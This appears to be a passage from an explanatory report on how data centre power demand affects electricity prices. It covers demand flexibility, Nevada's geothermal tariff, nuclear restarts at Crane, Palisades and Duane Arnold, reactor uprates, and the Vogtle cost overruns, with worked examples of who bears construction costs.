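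The protection will last only if new generation keeps up with demand. When Darmouni and colleagues assume no new generation, Texas loses twice as much output as Virginia and the Carolinas, although it receives about 40% less data centre demand. Zhou and colleagues also found much higher prices by 2030 in their Texas simulation, even with new plants. Data centres needing 13.5 GW would already account for about 15% of Texas's record demand of 91,089 MW, set in July 2026.

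### Paying extra for geothermal power in Nevada

A utility that has to choose the cheapest supply can't easily buy clean power that is available all night. Nevada's clean transition tariff, which Google developed with the utility NV Energy, makes this possible by charging the customer the extra cost. Google uses the tariff to buy power from a 115 MW geothermal project that Fervo Energy is developing. Geothermal plants use underground heat and can run day and night.

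Lazard gives an illustrative cost of about $107 per MWh for this newer kind of geothermal plant. Suppose NV Energy could otherwise get power of similar value for $70. Google would pay the $37 difference, or about $34 million a year if the plant runs 90% of the time. Other customers would pay no more than without the deal, and the grid would gain a plant that helps on winter nights.

The result depends on the assumption that NV Energy would otherwise have paid $70. If it would have paid only $60, other customers would be covering $9 million a year of Google's geothermal power, so regulators have to check the value of the alternative as carefully as the price of the plant. The tariff suits companies willing to pay for clean power, but a data centre owner who only wants the lowest price has no reason to use it.

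### Using less power when supply is short

A data centre can also reduce the need for firm power by cutting its use for a few hours when supply is tight. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing US grids could serve 76 GW of new load if that load cut its yearly energy use by an average of 0.25%. For one data centre, that is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year, or cutting its use by 20% for about 110 hours.

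A little flexibility makes room for a lot of new load because utilities build for rare peaks. But the Duke estimate covers only spare generating capacity, not whether transmission lines could carry the power to each site. It also depends on plants that are now idle for much of the year. Running them more would use fuel and some of the reserve that protects against breakdowns, so the new load could still raise market prices.

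Researchers at MIT studied a different kind of flexibility, in which data centres postpone work. Their model planned new power plants as well as running existing ones, and they varied the share of work that could be moved and the length of the shift, from one hour to 24. *How AI data centers could lower consumer electricity prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that, in the published version of the study, flexible use cut system costs by up to 5% in Texas, 4% in the mid-Atlantic region and 2% in the West. To get these savings, data centres had to move more than 20% of their use, and in some cases 50%. Emissions could rise, because cheap night-time power comes from fossil fuels in some regions.

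Those requirements look demanding compared with test results so far. EPRI's field trials cut demand by 10% to 20% during peak events. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) lists nine demonstrations at real sites around the world. These demonstrations show the technology works, but operators who volunteer for a trial are probably more flexible than average.

An agreement Google filed with Indiana Michigan Power in 2025 would let the utility ask Google to cut its electricity use an unlimited number of times, for up to 12 hours in summer and 15 in winter, according to EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2025). Google would also transfer capacity from clean energy projects to the utility to help it meet PJM's requirements. The size of the cuts and most other details are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much capacity the deal replaces.

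At PJM's latest price, each 100 MW that a data centre can reliably cut avoids about $12 million a year in capacity purchases. But cuts limited to 12 or 15 hours are far too short for the cloudy week in the solar example. Flexible use works best for short peaks, and long shortages require another source of power. The Indiana contract partly allows for this, because Google could run generators on its sites if they meet PJM's rules.

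Many operators will be reluctant to cut their power use. Kay and colleagues note that data centres sell very high reliability to their customers, which makes frequent, unplanned cuts expensive. Moving work to another region also requires spare computers there. In Compute Heat Rate's *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*, the analyst Hans Royal argues that AI companies won't cut back voluntarily at any normal electricity price, because typical AI work would remain profitable up to about $6,350 per MWh. That figure comes from his own framework and is a rough guide at best, but his basic point is sound. A data centre will keep running at prices that might stop a factory, such as $100 per MWh, and leave others to pay the higher price.

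The same high profits could make operators accept flexibility in exchange for a faster grid connection. If giving up 0.25% of a year's computing lets a data centre connect a year earlier, it gains a full year of computing in return. Utilities may therefore get more flexibility by offering faster connections than lower prices.

With batteries, operators can avoid cutting their computing at all. *Storing Affordability* (Powell and Anderson, 2026) describes a federal laboratory project on how utilities, especially small public ones, could use storage to serve data centres without raising other customers' rates.

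### What planning models assume about building speed

Forecasts differ largely because forecasters disagree about how quickly developers will build. Kay and colleagues take the announced plans for new plants as given and assume that high prices won't attract any more before 2028, because new projects wait more than five years for a grid connection. In their highest case, demand exceeds supply in a significant number of hours.

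Darmouni and colleagues compare two extremes, in which developers build either nothing for the new demand by 2035 or enough for all of it. Neither is likely, so their results are more useful as limits than as forecasts.

Models that look for the cheapest long-run mix can be too optimistic in a different way, because they may choose plants that nobody can deliver on time. Blanford and colleagues say that supply chains, permitting and siting could hold back construction in their scenarios. In EPRI's *Regional Load Growth and Power Sector Decarbonization*, higher demand roughly doubles the rate at which developers add solar, wind and storage, and even the rate under lower demand exceeds what they have achieved in the past. Doubling gas construction before 2030 would be even harder because of the wait for turbines.

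EPRI's 2026 scenarios leave out data centres' ability to cut their use at peak times, so they overestimate how much new capacity the grid needs. Slow construction probably causes a larger error in the next few years, because EPRI projects that US electricity use will grow by 2% to 3.6% a year, compared with 0.8% between 2019 and 2024.

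## Nuclear power: existing plants, restarts and new reactors

A nuclear reactor runs at close to full power for months at a time, which suits a data centre that runs around the clock. The reactor's effect on local rates depends on whether it adds new supply and on who pays if it costs more than planned. Technology companies have signed contracts with owners of plants that were already running, with owners who are restarting closed plants or upgrading working ones, and with developers of new reactor designs.

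US reactors produce about 90% of their maximum possible output over a year. They are expensive to build but relatively cheap to run, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power*, so owners have little reason to reduce their output. The 100 MW data centre in the previous section could match its yearly use with a 111 MW reactor instead of a 400 MW solar farm, without needing a battery for the night.

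The data centre would still need backup, because a reactor typically stops for about a month every 18 to 24 months to refuel. In 30 days the data centre uses 72,000 MWh, nine times the shortfall in the cloudy week. But the reactor's owner can schedule refuelling for spring or autumn, when the grid usually has spare power. An unexpected shutdown is harder to cover because the grid has to replace all of the reactor's output at once.

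### Buying from a plant that already runs

A working US reactor costs $26 to $36 per MWh to run, according to Lazard. At PJM's latest capacity price, a plant that runs all the time earns about $13 per MWh from capacity payments. If it also sells its energy for $50 per MWh, it earns more than $60 in total, so it would probably stay open without a data centre's contract.

In that case the contract adds no supply. As with Amazon's purchase from Talen, it mainly determines who gets a stable price. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year and buys 2 TWh of that from a reactor at $45 per MWh. When its contract ends, a technology company outbids the utility, which then has to pay $65 per MWh elsewhere. The utility's customers pay $40 million more a year, or 0.4 cents per kWh.

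A data centre's deal with a nuclear plant has a different effect if the reactor would otherwise have closed. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the 1,121 MW Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years from June 2027, when a state subsidy ends. Clinton's owner had planned to close it in 2017, and Illinois customers have since paid for the subsidy through their bills. If Meta's contract keeps Clinton open, it preserves supply for the whole region.

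But that depends on market prices after 2027, not in 2017. Plants with a single reactor, like Clinton, cost more to run than average, and extending a licence can require expensive repairs. Still, higher electricity prices make closure less likely, which weakens the case for counting such a contract as additional supply.

### Restarting closed reactors

Three US owners are trying to restart reactors that closed between 2019 and 2022. Power from these reactors is easier to count as additional because they were producing nothing.

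| Plant | Capacity | Buyers | Federal support | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Microsoft, for 20 years | $1bn loan | Restart planned for 2027 |
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | Two rural cooperatives | Loan guarantee of up to $1.52bn; over $1.3bn in awards to the buyers | Fuel loaded, but not yet running |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Google, for 25 years, and a local cooperative | Loan of up to $1.9bn | Restart planned for early 2029 |

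Crane, formerly Three Mile Island unit 1, will cost an estimated $1.6 billion to restart, according to ENR. That is about $1,900 per kilowatt, less than a new gas plant. Its owner, Constellation, doesn't disclose what Microsoft pays. In 2024, when the market price was around $50 per MWh, Morgan Stanley analysts estimated Microsoft's price at $98, Utility Dive reported. At those prices, Microsoft would pay about $316 million a year above the market price if the plant runs 90% of the time.

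Lazard estimates that power from the three restarted plants would cost about $71 per MWh on average over 20 years, or $39 with a federal tax credit. Microsoft's estimated price would therefore cover the restart without help from other electricity customers. The restart may not have needed such a high price, since the average cost with the credit is below even the 2024 market price. The contract's guarantee of 20 years of income, which makes it easier to borrow, may have mattered more than the price.

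The Crane restart is ahead of its original 2028 schedule. By late September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, had finished its environmental review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation had also applied for an exemption and three licence amendments.

FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of capacity rights from a plant in Philadelphia to Crane for part of its grid connection, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). If the Philadelphia plant would otherwise have kept selling that capacity, PJM will gain less than Crane's 835 MW.

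No technology company backs the Palisades restart. Wolverine Power Cooperative plans to buy 435 MW and Hoosier Energy 369 MW. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) called their contract the "economic impetus" for the restart, which is good evidence that the supply is additional. But Samilton (2024), in *Michigan co-op wins subsidy for costly electricity from Palisades nuclear plant*, reported that the power would cost more than gas or renewable power. USDA awarded the two cooperatives more than $1.3 billion, about a quarter of the value of their contracts, to reduce what their members pay. Federal taxpayers are therefore covering part of the cost that members would otherwise pay through their rates.

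Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant, first aimed to restart it in October 2025 and later expected to reconnect it to the grid by the end of February 2026 (Nuclear News, *Palisades*, 2026). The energy secretary forecast that it could restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, 2026).

On November 30 the Palisades reactor was still in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). A fuel assembly had tilted during loading in September, and workers needed a machine built for the job to retrieve it. Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat the reactor, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Holtec's contract requires it to supply power by March 2027.

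Restarting Duane Arnold looks more expensive than restarting Crane. Its federal loan alone could be worth $3,100 per kilowatt, according to figures in World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). Iowa's regulator approved the restart in June but asked for updates on the grid connection and the federal licence, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Iowa regulators clear key hurdle for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*. PNNL (2026) reported that the draft federal environmental assessment came out in August.

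Duane Arnold's owner, NextEra, says Iowa customers "will not bear any costs" of the power Google buys. The Central Iowa Power Cooperative is buying the rest of the plant's output on the same terms as Google, according to World Nuclear News' *Duane Arnold restart underpins NextEra Energy and Google collaboration*, so its members will pay more than other Iowans if the contract price is above the market price, and less if it is below. NextEra's assurance also doesn't cover any rise in market prices if Google's data centres need more power before 2029.

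Federal loans reduce interest costs. If Crane's $1 billion loan costs 3 percentage points less than private borrowing, it saves about $30 million in the first year, or $4.60 per MWh. But taxpayers take on some of the risk that the owner can't repay.

Together the three restarts would supply about 2,250 MW, roughly an eighth of the new grid connections data centres are expected to need each year until 2030. Few other closed US reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

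### More output from working reactors

Owners can also increase a reactor's output by replacing turbines and other equipment, a change called an uprate. Patel (2026) reported in *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* that Google and Constellation signed a 20-year contract in October 2026 that supports uprates at 11 reactors in PJM. The deal is worth $4.3 billion, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*.

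If all of that money pays for equipment, the extra capacity costs about $4,800 per kilowatt, twice as much as a new gas plant. But a working reactor already has its staff, site and grid connection. At a yearly charge of 10% of the investment, the equipment would cost about $61 per MWh. Fuel would add about $9, for a total of about $70, which is roughly Lazard's estimate for a restart.

The 890 MW would cover about 13% of PJM's latest capacity shortage. Owners usually install the equipment while a reactor is down for refuelling, so the extra output is added in stages over several years. Some of it might have been added without Google. In 2023, Constellation announced an $800 million plan to add about 135 MW at two Illinois plants, and PJM's capacity prices have risen steeply since then.

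One contract can include both new and existing supply. In January 2026 Meta agreed to buy about 2,600 MW from three nuclear plants owned by Vistra. Uprates (capacity increases at the plants) due by the early 2030s account for 433 MW, and the rest comes from capacity that already exists. Only about a sixth of the total is therefore clearly new supply, unless the contract also prevents a closure.

### Agreements for new reactors

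Most of the technology companies' agreements for new reactors are for small ones, which produce up to about 350 MW each. Developers hope to make many of the parts in factories and build the same design repeatedly. The dates in the table are the companies' own targets.

| Companies | Planned reactors | Target for first power |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Kairos Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority | 50 MW in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as the first part of a 500 MW programme | 2030 |
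| Amazon and X-energy | 320 MW in Washington State, with room for 960 MW | 2030s |
| Meta and TerraPower | Up to eight reactors, starting with two that total 690 MW | 2032 |
| Meta and Oklo | Up to 1,200 MW in Ohio | 2030 |

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal utility that serves Tennessee and parts of six other states. In August 2025 it agreed to buy the power from Kairos's Oak Ridge plant, while Google gets credit for the clean energy. TVA's chief executive said Google was taking on some of the cost and risk of a first-of-a-kind project so that TVA's customers would not have to bear them. The terms are not public, so outsiders can't check how much of a cost overrun TVA might still have to pay.

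The plant is too small to affect TVA's rates much. It would produce about 0.4 TWh a year. Even if TVA paid $50 per MWh more than its next-best alternative would cost, the extra $20 million a year would add only about 0.01 cents per kWh across the roughly 160 billion kWh TVA sells annually.

The NRC issued construction permits for the Kairos plant in November 2024 and for TerraPower's first plant, in Wyoming, in March 2026. Each plant also needs an operating licence before it can start. Holtec wants to build two small reactors at Palisades, and its chief executive expects them to produce power by 2031, Nuclear News reported. The two cooperatives have an option to buy power from them.

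Developers are also returning to large reactors. The board of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, approved a proposal from the investment firm Brookfield to complete two unfinished reactors at the V.C. Summer site, according to Nuclear News (2025). Santee Cooper and its partner abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and their customers have kept paying for them even though they never produced power.

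### What happened at Vogtle

The best evidence on construction costs comes from Plant Vogtle in Georgia, where Georgia Power and several partners built the only two US reactors both started and finished this century. Regulators authorised a total of $14 billion in 2009, but the final cost was more than twice that, according to Capitol Beat (2023).

The approved schedule had the reactors running by April 2016 and April 2017. They entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. Georgia Power owns just under half of the project, and its share of the construction costs rose from $4.4 billion to a forecast $10.2 billion, net of a refund, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023).

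The main contractor, Westinghouse, had signed a largely fixed-price contract that was supposed to limit the cost, but the company went bankrupt in March 2017. Its parent, Toshiba, paid Georgia Power about $1.5 billion under a guarantee, far less than the eventual overrun.

Georgia's regulators then had to decide whether to continue the project. Their staff advised them to reject any price above $9 billion because customers would not benefit beyond that point, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Public Service Commission stiffs Georgia Power customers, greenlights Plant Vogtle cost increases*. The commission approved about $1.5 billion more. The centre opposed the decision, but the problem it describes is common to large projects. Once a utility has spent billions of dollars, finishing can look cheaper than switching to an alternative, even if the project as a whole is a bad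 deal.

In December 2023 the Georgia Public Service Commission let Georgia Power charge customers for $7.6 billion of the $10.2 billion. Customers took on about 55% of the increase over the original construction budget, and the company took on 45%. The commission considered both whether managers had acted prudently and whether the result was reasonable, even if nobody had made a clear mistake. But the final figure came from a settlement. Without it, one expert witness for the commission's staff would have recommended disallowing more, including some of the cost of fuel that Georgia Power bought because the reactors were late.

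Customers also began paying before the reactors produced electricity, because a change in state law let Georgia Power collect its financing costs during construction. This avoided some interest and reduced the certified cost from $6.4 billion to $6.1 billion, but households paid a monthly surcharge for years, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

When the first reactor opened, the typical household's bill rose by $5.42 a month. Newsday (2023) reported that the commission approved another $8.95 a month, on a bill of $157, to take effect when the second one opened. Together, the increases add $172 a year, or 9% to 10% of the earlier bill. For a household using 1,000 kWh a month, that is about 1.4 cents per kWh.

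*Plant Vogtle*, a report by critics of the project, gives a much higher figure, a 23.7% increase in residential base rates. Base rates exclude fuel and some other charges, so the same increase should be a larger percentage of base rates than of the whole bill. But the gap is so large that the figure may also include other increases.

If Georgia Power had built Vogtle for data centres, a minimum bill based on the original budget would have covered less than half of the construction cost.

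### How new reactors compare on cost

These are Lazard's 2026 estimates without subsidies. The wind and solar figures include the reserve charge from the previous section.

| Supply | Cost ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|
| Restarted reactors | About 71 |
| New combined-cycle gas | 51–129 |
| Same, at recent quotes for plants due after 2028 | About 107 |
| New onshore wind in PJM, with reserve charge | 98 |
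| New solar in PJM, with reserve charge | 123 |
| New solar and batteries in PJM, with reserve charge | 167 |
| New small reactors | About 214 |
| New large reactors | 175–255 |

The range for large reactors is based entirely on Vogtle. The figure for small reactors is even less certain, because it is based on the published budgets of three projects that won't open until 2030 or later. A federal tax credit would lower the small-reactor figure to about $180.

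New reactors cost more than every alternative in the table, except perhaps solar with batteries. S&P Global's estimate of $130 for off-grid solar and batteries in West Texas is also lower than a new reactor's cost, but it doesn't cover cloudy weeks. A reactor could compare better where there is less sun and wind, or for a company that wants clean power every hour.

These figures depend heavily on interest rates. In Lazard's main case, the overall cost of capital is 7.7% and power from a large reactor costs an average of $215 per MWh. At 4.2%, the average falls to $130, while the average for a gas plant falls only from $90 to $74. Cheap public loans can therefore make a reactor much more competitive, but its power would still cost more than power from gas.

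### A reactor that costs 50% more than planned

Suppose a 500 MW reactor should cost $8,000 per kilowatt, or $4 billion, and runs 90% of the time. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026) gives a formula that, without tax credits, simplifies to:

cost per MWh = yearly charge on the investment / yearly output + running cost per MWh

At a yearly charge of 10%, the investment costs $400 million a year. Spread over 3.94 million MWh, that is $101 per MWh, and running costs of $30 per MWh bring the total to $131. If the reactor costs $6 billion instead, someone has to pay another $200 million a year, and the total rises to $182 per MWh.

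A 500 MW data centre uses all of the reactor's output, and the utility's other customers use 10 TWh a year. The table shows how much more they pay because of the overrun.

| Arrangement | Who pays the extra $200m a year | Increase for others (cents/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre buys from an independent owner at a fixed $131 per MWh | The owner | 0 |
| Utility builds; data centre pays the actual cost | Data centre | 0 |
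| Utility builds; everyone shares the overrun per kWh | Data centre $57m, others $143m | 1.4 |
| Utility builds; data centre pays only the planned cost | Others | 2.0 |
| Same, but regulators split the overrun as at Vogtle | Shareholders $90m, others $110m | 1.1 |

A fixed price for the data centre can therefore protect other customers or hurt them, depending on who builds the reactor. If an independent company builds it, that company bears any cost overrun. If a utility builds it, the utility's other customers pay for the overrun unless regulators refuse to let the utility charge them for it. A household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay up to $200 a year more if the overrun were passed on.

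Under the fixed-price contract, an owner losing $200 million a year may ask for a higher price, go bankrupt or abandon the reactor before it is finished. Other customers would not owe anything for the construction, but the data centre would still need 500 MW from another source, and that demand could raise market prices.

Delay also raises the cost of construction. If the utility has spent the full $6 billion and the reactor then sits idle for a year, a 7.42% return adds about $445 million. At the same yearly charge, that adds another $11 per MWh over the reactor's life.

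### Long life and stable fuel costs

A reactor can produce cheap power for decades after customers have paid for it. Palisades began operating in 1971, and Holtec expects the restarted plant to run for at least another 30 years. Georgia's regulators are spreading Vogtle's cost over about 60 years. If a new reactor were still running after customers had paid it off, at today's operating cost of $26 to $36 per MWh, its power would cost much less than power from a new gas plant.

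But the gap between the length of the contract and the life of the plant is even wider than for Meta's gas plants in Louisiana. If a utility spreads the $4 billion reactor's cost evenly over 60 years and the data centre leaves after 20, other customers are left to pay nearly $2.7 billion.

Fuel is a small part of a reactor's cost. A 25% change in the fuel price moves the cost of nuclear power by about $3 per MWh, compared with $7 for a combined-cycle gas plant, according to Lazard. Interest rates can matter more. Raising the cost of capital from 7.7% to 8.8% adds $36 per MWh to the cost of power from a new large reactor, compared with $7 for a gas plant. A utility that chooses nuclear over gas is therefore less exposed to fuel prices but more exposed to interest rates during construction.

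### Can repeated building bring costs down?

Supporters of nuclear power also expect construction costs to fall as builders gain experience. Industry experts told Lazard that the second reactor at Vogtle cost about 30% less than the first. If construction costs fell by 30% two more times, power from a large reactor would cost about $102 per MWh, close to the recent quotes for gas.

The evidence for that is thin because it comes from one pair of reactors on the same site, and Lazard divided the cost between them using the experts' suggestions rather than separate accounts. Ontario, which is building four small reactors at Darlington, has budgeted less for each of the later ones than for the first, but has not finished any of them.

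Learning also depends on building the same design again with experienced workers. Google, Amazon and Meta are backing four different designs, so their orders are split among developers. This is a reasonable way to find out which design works best, but it may delay any savings. V.C. Summer has an advantage because it uses the same design as Vogtle. The industry also had seven years to fix problems with that design, between the two projects' troubles in 2017 and Vogtle's completion in 2024.

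### The cost of waiting

New reactors will arrive too late to help with PJM's current shortage, since the earliest target date in the table is 2030. Vogtle was seven years late, and even Palisades, which already had a reactor, turbine and grid connection, has missed its first restart date by more than a year.

If a 500 MW data centre opens in 2027 and its reactor opens in 2033, other customers could pay an extra $50 million a year in market costs, as in the theory section's example, or $300 million over six years. A contract could require the data centre to bring temporary supply or compensate those customers until the reactor starts. Without such a term, other customers would pay for the delay even if the reactor's owner covered all of the construction overrun.
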